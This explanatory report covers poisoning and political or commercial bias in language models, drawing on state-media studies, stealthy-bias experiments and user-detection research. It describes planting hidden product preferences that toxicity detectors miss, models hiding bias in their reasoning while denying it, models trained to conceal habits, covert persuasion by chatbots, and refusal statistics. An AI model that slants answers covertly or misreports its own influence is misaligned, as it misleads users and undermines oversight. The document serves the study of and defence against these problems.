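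The Pravda network's claims can also reach training data through Wikipedia. CheckFirst, in *“Pravda” Network*, counted more than 1,900 links to the network across 44 language editions, including 922 in Russian and 580 in Ukrainian. A link adds only an address to a corpus, and some of these links may be in articles about propaganda. But where an editor relied on a Pravda story for a claim, that claim is now in an encyclopedia that developers value as training text.

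### Marketing and protest

Companies also publish or edit web text so that AI tools will find their products and recommend them. This is called generative engine optimisation, and it is the chatbot equivalent of search engine optimisation. Miller counts more than 50 companies in this business and cites a forecast that the market will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to more than $17 billion by 2034. Some of the work is creating new pages for brands. Hannah Perry of Demos told Nilsson-Julien that it also includes editing existing content through Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

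These techniques mostly target retrieval, where a client can see results within days. eSecurity Planet's *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* describes a test of five models on web content that promoted false claims. Fake endorsements written as editorial reviews worked best. Llama-4-Maverick promoted the false claims in up to 98% of runs, while Grok and Claude Haiku were highly resistant. According to the blog beeweststudio (2026), Google updated its spam policies in May 2026 to state that attempts to manipulate AI answers break its rules.

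Marketing text may also affect training, even if nobody planned it. A page written to influence a chatbot's search tool will still be online when a crawler next visits, and it may pass the quality filters because it resembles a helpful answer. The experiment on fake endorsements measured only retrieval, so it is unclear how much of this text later shows up as a preference in a trained model.

Poison Fountain, a protest project that appeared in January 2026, aims to damage the models themselves. Its anonymous organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity, and they asked website owners to help feed AI companies' crawlers code with subtle errors. Because the project tries to make models worse in general, its faulty code has to compete with a vast amount of working code. Developers can also test code by running it, but they have no such check for a planted opinion about printers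 or a war.

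## State-controlled media in training data

Nobody has yet measured how text from the Pravda network affects a model trained on it. There is better evidence about ordinary state-controlled news, which has been on the web for much longer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies of how such news affects language models, five of them about China.

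Governments published most of this text for human readers, so it isn't poison in the strict sense. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models in the past. But training works the same way whatever the publisher intended, so state media is the best available test of whether coordinated text in a corpus biases the chatbots people use.

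The six studies don't directly test whether state media in the training data changed the answers of commercial models, because no outsider can retrain a model like ChatGPT without that media and compare the results. Only one study changed what a model trained on, and it used a small open model. The others show that state wording is in the training data, and that commercial models answer as one would expect if that wording had influenced them.

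### State wording in a Chinese corpus

Waight and colleagues first compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl, with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

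The researchers scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 by how many five-word sequences the two shared, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring just above 0.2. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, the share was close to the overall rate. So state wording is most common on the subjects where a government would most want to influence an answer.

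Most of the matches shared only a passage with the state text, and only 12% came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's and a machine manufacturer's. A developer who blocked every known government and news site would still have kept most of the state wording.

The researchers also say that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio counts matching wording on any site, but only Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own domain. When they searched all sites for Wikipedia's wording too, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1, which is still large.

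Commercial developers might have filtered this material out, so the next study tested whether their models could reproduce it. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state collections and gave the first ten words of each to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, which was at least as high as the rate for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

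Many of the phrases are official slogans that recur in all kinds of documents. A model that completes one was probably trained on it, but the slogan may have come from a company's website rather than a newspaper. Both studies are descriptive, and neither tests whether the text changed a model's opinions.

### Training a model on scripted news

Only the third study can show state media causing a bias. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with very little Chinese in its training data, and trained copies of it further on Chinese documents. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then tuned every copy on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions.

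Each copy answered 144 Chinese-language questions about China. GPT-4o compared every answer with one from a Llama that had received only the English tuning, and picked the answer more favourable to China. If the added text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked each model's answer about half the time. It picked the answer from the copy retrained on 6,400 scripted articles almost 80% of the time.

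All three kinds of Chinese text made the model more favourable, so some of that 80% comes from training on Chinese text in general. But scripted news had the largest effect, even compared with other state-controlled news about similar events. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy after training on 64,000 documents, the copy trained on web pages answered yes, as the original model had, while the copy trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

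The English tuning didn't remove the bias, so the result is also relevant to post-training. The bias spread to questions in Japanese and, more weakly, Korean, two languages that share some tokens with Chinese.

However, the proportion of scripted news was unrealistic. The 6,400 articles made up the whole of the last stage before tuning, whereas in a commercial corpus they would be scattered among billions of documents. The researchers acknowledge that models are more influenced by text they trained on recently. The 80% figure is how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. The experiment shows that scripted news can bias a model, but not how much of ChatGPT's bias comes from it.

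### The same questions in Chinese and English

A model tends to draw more on training text in the language of the question, so if state media has influenced commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues first tested this on answers GPT-3.5 generated in November 2023. Nine assistants compared its Chinese and English answers to 70 questions about China. One answer in each pair was translated so that both were in the same language and the assistants couldn't tell which was which. They chose the originally Chinese answer 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions that weren't about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, no different from guessing.

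In 2024 the researchers repeated the test on more models, with 828 questions about six countries and language models as judges. The judges rated GPT-4o's Chinese answer as more favorable to China in 84.0% of comparisons and GPT-3.5's in 72.6%. The figures were 88.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus and 68.8% for its Claude Sonnet. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

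The second audit, run in September 2024, used real people's questions that mentioned Xi or the Chinese Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The audit doesn't show how often users get such answers, because the researchers selected the questions by subject. In their wider sample of political requests to ChatGPT, half were requests to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work, which suggests that the bias could matter most in these uses.

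These audits show that changing the language of a question changes the answer. They can't show why, because state media is only one of many differences between the Chinese and English web. They also don't show which answer is more accurate, since the Chinese answer may be too favorable, the English one too harsh, or both.

### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media explains the gap, the gap should be larger where the press is less free. The last study tested this for 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers. In early 2025 the researchers asked four models 4,941 questions, about 134 per country, in both English and the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

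The less free a country's press, the more often the models gave the more favourable answer in its national language. For the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, and the two GPT models were somewhat more critical in the national language.

This is a correlation across 37 countries, and asking thousands of questions doesn't increase that sample size. Turkmenistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan have little press freedom, but they also share a Soviet past and have relatively little text on the web, so it is hard to tell which of these factors matters.

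The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. The pattern didn't appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so the models weren't just writing more warmly about everything in Turkmen, for example. The pattern also held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

### Newer models

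The models in the article were out of date by the time it was published, so the researchers reran the recitation test, the main Chinese–English audit and the 37-country comparison on models current in 2026.

According to *Model Audit*, a page on the researchers' companion website, all nine newer models gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. *Cross-National Audit* again reports more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. In both reruns, the researchers left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. In the original audits, they had usually counted a refusal as the less favourable answer, so the old and new percentages aren't strictly comparable.

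*Memorization Evidence* shows that newer models also recited more of the state phrases. Some of that rise may come from the method, because the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without commentary and allowed them longer outputs, which gave them more room to produce a match.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave answers about China that were strongly favourable to Beijing even in English. *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares the models with each other, ranks it as the most favourable to China in both languages. Comparing its Chinese and English answers makes it look fairly even-handed, because the judges preferred the Chinese answer about China only 59% of the time. This language comparison can only detect a bias that differs between languages, so it would miss a campaign that planted the same claim equally well in both.

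### Why small languages are more exposed

The Chinese government's text is diluted by the other text on China's web, which is one of the largest in the world. In a language with little text online, a few state outlets can supply a large part of the corpus.

Li, Haider and colleagues measured this in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), using a dataset called WorldStateMedia. They searched two open corpora made from Common Crawl for pages from state media and found 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. About half were repeat copies from different crawls. "State media" here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so the table separates them from outlets under government editorial control. The last column is the product of the other two.

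| Language | State media, share of all web pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | Controlled outlets, share of all web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

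The Uyghur figure covers more than Chinese government text, because the "controlled" label has also applied to the US government's foreign broadcasters since 2025.

Added pages have the most effect where few others exist, as with the little-known product in the earlier example. There are many state media pages in Russian and Chinese, but they make up only 1.0% of Russian web text and 0.2% of Chinese web text.

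The 0.2% for Chinese comes from Li and colleagues, who counted pages on the outlets' own sites. The 1.64% comes from Waight and colleagues, who looked for state wording anywhere. Only 12% of their matches were on known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%, so the two figures need not conflict. The figures in the table may therefore understate how far state wording has spread.

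A government's influence also depends on how many countries use its language. A government that publishes in Spanish competes with newspapers in some twenty other countries, but hardly anyone outside Turkmenistan publishes news in Turkmen. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country.

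Independent news is also becoming harder to collect. Among state media pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent outlets blocking crawlers. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% of English pages to about 0.18%. In a small language, though, the loss of two or three independent newspapers could leave almost no news except what the government controls. Developers can remove known propaganda sites, as TildeOpen's developers did, but in such a language they may have little else to train on.

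State media that makes up a large share of the training data doesn't necessarily have a proportionate influence on a model's answers, since a model can answer a question in Uyghur using what it learned in other languages. Li and colleagues tested the effect of state media through retrieval, without training any models. They gave four models state media articles to read before asking which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The articles moved the answers towards the claims of the country that published them. Answers differed most between languages when the models read a country's English-language articles, which were written for foreigners.

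### Other explanations for the language gap

People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English. This probably explains part of the gap, since even ordinary Chinese web pages made Llama more favourable. It doesn't easily explain why scripted news had a larger effect, or why some models gave more favourable answers about North Korea in Chinese. If national pride explained the whole gap, Danish and Finnish should show the same one.

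Culture and state control are hard to separate, however, because censorship also removes criticism from ordinary pages. Waight and colleagues count this as state influence, which is reasonable for their purpose, but data poisoning requires a distinction between adding text and suppressing it. A government can do both, while an outside injector can only add text. Some of the effect in these studies may come from the missing criticism, which an injector could not reproduce.

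Post-training is another possible cause, and it clearly matters in Chinese models. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes research on DeepSeek-R1 in which sensitive facts appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its final answer. Missing training data can't explain that, since the model had the facts. American developers have no obvious reason to make their models praise Beijing in Chinese, but they may do most of their tuning in English. That could make the English answers more cautious and leave the Chinese ones closer to the corpus, in which case the favourable tone would still come from the training data. Uneven tuning also wouldn't explain the 37-country pattern, because Icelandic and Estonian presumably get little tuning either.

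Developers may also be following local law. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (Oversight Board, 2026) examined whether models reflect national laws against criticising leaders. *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that ten models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning five restrictive countries and 14% concerning five freer ones, although the researchers sent the requests from Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi and none about Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal law.

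Refusals can't explain the whole language gap, because it remained when Waight and colleagues excluded refused questions from their reruns. But a model that has learned to be careful about Xi might also soften its answers without refusing. Training data, tuning and caution about the law could all widen the gap, and none of the audits of commercial models can measure how much each contributes.

### How ordinary corpora lean

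A corpus can lean politically even if no government or spammer has tried to influence it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families and used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, 3.8% of the sampled documents leaned left, 2.2% leaned right, and the rest were neutral. Most of the neutral documents were not about politics.

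Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio ranged from 1.7 to 2.6 in the four sets used for the original training, and was 4.5 and 6.3 in two sets used for post-training. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

Ceron and colleagues also compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' answers to statements from European voting guides. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together. Before any post-training, most of the base models leaned the same way as their data.

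That correlation is weaker evidence of cause than it looks, because the four original training sets correlate so closely with each other (0.96 on average) that a model would probably match a corpus it had never trained on almost as well as its own. The study also covered only English.

Training data isn't neutral even when nobody has tampered with it, so a chatbot's preference for higher welfare spending, for example, doesn't prove that somebody planted that preference. Injected text would be especially hard to detect if it pushed in the same direction as the data's existing lean.

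## Why a poisoned model's answers pass as neutral

A chatbot can have a planted preference about one product or country and still keep its polite tone and its usual answers on other subjects, so it can still look neutral. The political lean of ordinary training data goes unnoticed for much the same reasons, so some of the best evidence about hidden bias comes from models with no sign of poisoning.

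### A bias that stays on its subject

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) measure a hidden bias in two ways. The preference rate is how often a model expresses the bias when asked about the relevant subject. The leakage rate is how often the bias appears in answers about unrelated subjects. They call a bias stealthy when adding it to a model raises the preference rate but not the leakage rate.

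One of the planted biases was a preference for the soft drink Fanta in a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The preference rate was the share of answers that named Fanta across 50 questions about soft drinks, and the leakage rate was the same share across 60 open-ended questions on other subjects. During training, the preference rate rose before the leakage rate did, so for a while the model favoured Fanta when asked about soft drinks and hardly ever mentioned it otherwise.

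Talaei and colleagues deliberately chose a copy of the model from that stage. Someone who posts text on web pages can't decide when a developer stops training, so some planted biases will probably show up in unrelated answers. The student models in Feng and colleagues' experiments, for example, mentioned their teacher model's favourite animal in answers to everyday requests. Users would soon complain if a chatbot praised Fanta while explaining mortgages.

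Random testing is a poor way to find a bias that doesn't leak. Suppose that one question in 10,000 is about kettles, and that the chatbot slants every answer to such a question. The chance that a test of n random questions includes at least one about kettles is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

Asking 1,000 questions gives only a 9.5% chance of getting at least one slanted answer. Asking 10,000 raises the chance to 63%, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000. If the preference rate is 70% rather than 100%, only about one in 14,300 questions gets a slanted answer, and a 95% chance of seeing one requires about 43,000 questions. At that rate, a chatbot that answered 100 million questions a day would still give 7,000 slanted answers daily.

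Even a tester who asked about kettles might not detect the poisoning. They would see one answer recommending Tarrow over Belvane, and a fair chatbot that had to pick one of two equally good brands would recommend Tarrow about half the time.

A tester who already suspected a bias about kettles could easily confirm it by asking 50 questions about them. But the attacker knows the subject and the defender has to guess it, which Talaei and colleagues call an asymmetry between attacker and defender. Ready-made bias tests cover familiar categories such as gender and race, so they would miss a bias about kettles, and few people would think to write a test for one.

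### What the detectors measure

Developers also run automatic detectors over training data and answers, but most look for offensive language, and a planted preference can be expressed without it.

The most detailed evidence comes from Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*. They tuned Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, on about 10,000 examples covering 20 tasks. Only 25 of the examples (0.25%) were poisoned. Each poisoned example summarised a product review and promoted an invented company called Gibble.

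After this tuning, the model promoted Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries and in none of its answers on other tasks. Talaei and colleagues call these figures the preference rate and the leakage rate. The model did about as well as a clean model on 500 multiple-choice questions from five school and university subjects.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Gemma2-2B, on the poisoned model's answers. The smaller model promoted Gibble in 76.9% of its review summaries, and again in none of its other answers. In one published example, a customer complains that a glass broke and cut their feet. The smaller model's summary describes the fault accurately, then suggests looking for a more reliable product at Gibble Shopping, which most readers would take as helpful advice.

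The rise from 69.4% to 76.9% is small compared with the variation between training runs, but the student also promoted Gibble more often than its teacher in three other pairings of models, by 2 to 19 percentage points. This is probably because the student was trained on far more poisoned examples. It was trained on 5,000 of the teacher's answers, including 500 on the target task. If the teacher promoted Gibble in 69.4% of those 500, the student's training set would include about 350 promotions, or 7% of the total, compared with 25 in the teacher's.

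The same reasoning applies to a second version of the attack, in which 50 poisoned examples covered many tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher promoted Gibble in 5.6% of answers and the student in 33.4%. About 70% of the student's training examples would have contained a promotion. A bias this widespread reaches more users but is much easier to notice.

Chaudhari and colleagues ran several detectors on the poisoned training answers for review summaries, and on clean answers to the same requests.

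| Detector | What it looks for | Clean answers | Poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Hateful or offensive language | 0% toxic | 0% toxic |
| Regard | Positive or negative attitudes, especially towards social groups | 61.4% negative, 3.1% positive | 32.9% negative, 19.0% positive |
| Honest | Hurtful words about people | 0.006 | 0.008 |

Regard rated the poisoned answers as more balanced than the clean ones, probably because an accurate summary of a complaint sounds negative and a friendly recommendation at the end makes it less negative. The poisoned answers also had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for other training examples, so a filter that removes improbable text would have kept them.

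None of these results is surprising, since the detectors were right not to flag an advertisement for a shop as hate speech. In a fairer final test, the researchers asked a general-purpose language model, Qwen2-32B, to rate each answer for any kind of bias on a scale from 1 to 10. The poisoned summaries got low scores, with the same spread as the scores for clean text from other tasks, such as news summaries.

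That was a hard test, because the researchers had already revised the poisoned answers until a smaller model from the same family found little bias in them. A newer rater might do better. Chaudhari and colleagues also expect that a rater could find the bias if it were told which one to look for.

The attack required adding examples to the tuning data, which a dishonest contractor might manage but someone posting on web pages could not. The figure of 25 examples is therefore a poor guide to how many web pages an injector would need. The detector results are more widely relevant, because a promotional claim on a web page can be just as polite.

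Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, found a similar gap between tone and content. They tuned small open models on ordinary instructions plus a few poisoned examples, each pairing a question in African American Vernacular English with an answer based on a racial stereotype. They asked the models questions in the dialect, scored the answers with a toxicity detector, and had GPT-4o check them for ten stereotypes.

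Trained on 50 poisoned examples and 15,000 clean ones, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had an average toxicity score of 0.96, versus 0.60 for the clean model. GPT-4o still found stereotypes in its answers, including the claim that Black people are unintelligent or lazy. With the same mixture, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored slightly below its clean level for toxicity, yet GPT-4o found stereotypes in 38% of its answers. The Qwen result is less clear because the model sometimes answered in Chinese, which lowered its toxicity score, and because the table of stereotype results omits the clean model.

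Toxicity rose in some of the study's tests. With 200 poisoned examples, the Llama model's score jumped to 66.1, and 50 were enough to raise a larger Llama model's score from 5.3 to 16.6. Poisoning with hateful stereotypes often makes a model's language more offensive, but the study supports the narrower point that a low toxicity score doesn't rule out bias.

### How training loses the source

A person who finds a claim through a search engine can see which site it came from. If the site is called Tarrow Kettle Reviews and every article on it praises Tarrow, the reader can discount the claim. A chatbot that learned the same claim in training states it in the same tone it would use for a finding from an independent laboratory.

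Information about sources is lost during training because the text a model learns from usually doesn't include the page's address, and the parameters don't record which pages contributed to a prediction. Text from a thousand satisfied owners can raise the probability of the words "Tarrow is known for its reliability", but so can many pages from one marketing department, and readers can't tell from the sentence which of them did.

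A model can learn which sources are reliable when the text names them. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes an experiment that tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots. Each description cited one of two invented news sources, TechNews or BusinessNews, which disagreed with each other. Other training examples showed which source was usually right. The models learned to give the more reliable source's answer, even when that source was right only 75% of the time.

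This ability is a weak defence against injected text. A comment under a newspaper article may have no named source, or may seem to come from the newspaper itself. Models also rarely see examples showing which of two kettle reviewers to believe. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that models settle conflicts in their training data by how often a claim appears or how trustworthy its source looks, both of which an injector can influence.

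*Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (2023) argued that models should point users to the training text behind their answers. It also warned that people might trust such citations without checking them.

Chatbots that search the web give links, but a link doesn't account for everything in the answer. The answer also depends on which pages the model uses and how it describes them, and the model may not treat them as a careful reader would. In an experiment in *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise two sources and ignore the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters, the unreliable source still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

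### Bias without a false sentence

An answer can favour one side even if every sentence in it is true. The chatbot that mentioned Belvane's leaking lids said nothing false about Belvane, but it left out the equally common complaints about Tarrow. Alber and colleagues' fact-checking program compares statements with a database, so it cannot flag a complaint that the answer leaves out.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, measured this kind of selection in ordinary commercial models. In one test, a user with an interesting job is offered better-paid but duller work at another company. The user asks only for research papers on how much interesting work matters, with two-sentence summaries. The researchers changed the names of the two companies and compared the answers.

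One of the papers cited, *Crafting a Job* (2001), argues that employees can reshape their work to make it more meaningful, which in this situation is an argument for taking the duller job. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, cited the paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic.

The summaries of the paper changed too. Some said that there are limits to how far anyone can reshape an unsuitable job, and others stressed how much freedom a team leader has to do so. Another model scored each summary from 0 (favors staying) to 100 (favors leaving). The average was 60 when the offer came from Anthropic and 53 when Anthropic was the current employer.

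The paper is real, and both kinds of summary are reasonable readings of it, so a user who looked it up would find nothing wrong. The bias shows only across many answers. A tester would need about 27 answers to each version of the question to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 50% and 15%, and would have to know which paper to count.

Nothing suggests that anybody planted this preference. Betley and colleagues suggest that it may come from Anthropic's written guidelines for Claude, which discuss the company's mission but also say that the model shouldn't favour Anthropic's interests when helping users. In this test, OpenAI's models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Google's Gemini had a slight bias against Google. The results aren't a fair ranking, because the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models and chose tests partly because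 they produced a bias. But they show that a preference can affect which evidence an answer includes, and a planted preference could presumably do the same.

### No clean copy to compare with

Users of a commercial chatbot have no clean copy to compare it with, as researchers do, and the developer may not have one either.

If the poison was in the tuning data, the developer can compare the tuned model with the clean version from before tuning. The detection method that Talaei and colleagues propose relies on having such a clean copy. If the poison was in the original web corpus, the base model is already poisoned, and every later version is built from it. To make a clean copy, the developer would have to find the poisoned pages and repeat the most expensive stage of training without them.

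Comparing a model with other companies' models is an imperfect test for poisoning. The other models may have trained on the same web pages and picked up the same preference, in which case their agreement would look like confirmation that the answer is neutral. If the models disagree, the cause could be any of the many other differences in their data and tuning.

A tester can instead change one detail of a question and see whether the answer changes, as Graf and colleagues did with company names. Betley and colleagues use a formula to estimate how many answers a bias must have affected. Suppose that a share b of the answers are biased and always favour Tarrow, and that the rest favour Tarrow at the normal rate, p₀. The total share favouring Tarrow is then

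p = b + (1 − b)p₀

which gives

b = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

If a chatbot normally prefers the first of two kettles 50% of the time, but 60% of the time when the first is a Tarrow, then b = 0.1/0.5, or 20%. A fifth of the answers were biased, but the formula can't identify which ones. Three quarters of the unbiased answers in a sample could favour Tarrow by chance, and each of these would look the same as a biased answer.

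The method also requires somebody to choose the detail to change and, like the name-swapping test, it can't show where a preference came from.

### Whether a model can report its own bias

Research on ordinary models gives little reason to trust a chatbot's answer about whether it favours a brand, although asking would be the easiest test.

Betley and colleagues asked models for the most accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a bet depended on the estimate. In one version, an estimate above a certain threshold would send money to a good cause and a lower one would send it to a bad cause. The other version reversed this, so a model that ignored the bet should have given estimates that favored the good cause about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time.

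The models differed in how openly their reasoning mentioned the bet. Qwen and Gemini models often wrote that they were aiming for the good side. Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet, but changed their assumptions until the estimate fell on the good side. In one case, the good side was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates fell from 54 million to 48 million, which it called its honest answer, then to 41 million and finally 36 million. Most final answers, across all the models, did not mention any influence from the bet.

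Betley and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' denials of bias. The models may be trying to be fair and be unable to detect that they are failing, or earlier training may have penalised admissions of bias and so taught them not to make any. In either case, a poisoned model could not be relied on to report its own bias.

A broader study suggests that models are poor at predicting their own particular habits. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how they would behave in situations from nine sets of tests, then compared the predictions with the models' actual behavior. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

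Across all the tests, the average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models could read the exact test questions, and to 0.28 when the researchers instead asked them about "capable AI agents in general". The models seem to have been describing a typical chatbot rather than themselves. They predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent, by about 15 percentage points. The newest and largest models did no better than the small ones.

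However, Jan Betley and other researchers reported in 2025 that models could describe behaviour they had learned from examples, even though no example described it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated these experiments with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They tuned one model to choose risky gambles over safe rewards, and another to write insecure code. When asked about its habit, for example whether it preferred risk or safety, the first model answered correctly 100% of the time. The second answered correctly 85% of the time when asked about its own. Two models that had learned to steer a conversation towards a secret word identified the word in 66% and 56% of their answers.

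These models had an easier task than a poisoned chatbot would, because they were asked about the right subject and their tuning had focused on a single habit. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, note that self-reports become much less accurate when the behaviour appears only under narrow conditions. They suggest that a model asked a general question about itself gives the standard description from its post-training, that it is helpful and harmless.

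Results for backdoors support this. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, explained to two poisoned models what a backdoor is and asked them to guess their own trigger. Neither model named any part of it, even in 200 attempts per prompt. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, asked a model with 52 planted habits 100 general questions about unusual behaviour, and its answers disclosed two of them. That model had also been trained to conceal its habits, which web text would not normally do. In both studies, additional specialised training made the models' reports more accurate.

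A preference bias has no trigger, so it might be easier for a model to report than a backdoor. But a model may also have learned the preference as a fact about the world. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The model then used the wrong temperature in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven. When the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense, it gave up few of its false beliefs. It also usually defended them in debates with another model.

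Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable, but a claim that one brand is more reliable than another doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned firmly. The documents in that experiment were far more concentrated than injected text in a web corpus would be. Also, none of these studies examined a model's answers about a preference planted during its original training. If such a preference works like the false baking temperature, the model could answer that it has no favourite kettle brand and still recommend Tarrow, because it would have learned Tarrow's reliability as a fact about kettles.

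## Why users do not notice the bias

In most experiments on whether people notice a chatbot's bias, researchers instructed the model to favour something, and in others they used an unmodified commercial model. None of them used a poisoned model, but the results probably apply to poisoned models too. Somebody who reads that Tarrow kettles are "the safer choice for most homes" can't tell whether the sentence came from a hidden instruction, a poisoned corpus or a fair look at the evidence.

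The size of the effects is less likely to carry over to poisoned models. An instructed model can follow its instructions in every relevant conversation and adapt its arguments to each user, whereas a planted preference only makes some sentences more likely and may be weak after post-training.

### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, and told them they would receive it afterwards. The software randomly picked a fifth of the books on offer to be "sponsored", so these were no better than the others on average, and someone who ignored all promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

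One group used a search engine, and the other four used a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
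| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion had a large effect on what people chose, while the chat format alone made little difference. The persuasive chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 38.8 points. If 22.4% would have chosen one anyway, it changed the choice of about half of the remaining 77.6%. The chatbot that hid its intent changed the choice of about a quarter of them. Results were similar for all five models.

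Detection accuracy measures how well participants identified the sponsored books, not the share of people who noticed something. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who said no scored zero.

With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of participants reported a bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the 17.9% in the table. With the chatbot that hid its intent, 14.6% reported a bias, and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored. With either chatbot, most participants reported no bias, but those who reported one could usually say what the chatbot was promoting.

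Even the 14.6% may overstate how many people the chatbot's behaviour alerted. In the search group, those who reported a bias were right about only 24.4% of the books, which is close to guessing. Dividing the group's 2.9% accuracy by 24.4% implies that about 12% of the group reported a bias. The chatbot that hid its intent nearly doubled the share of sponsored choices, but only slightly more people suspected it than suspected an ordinary search page.

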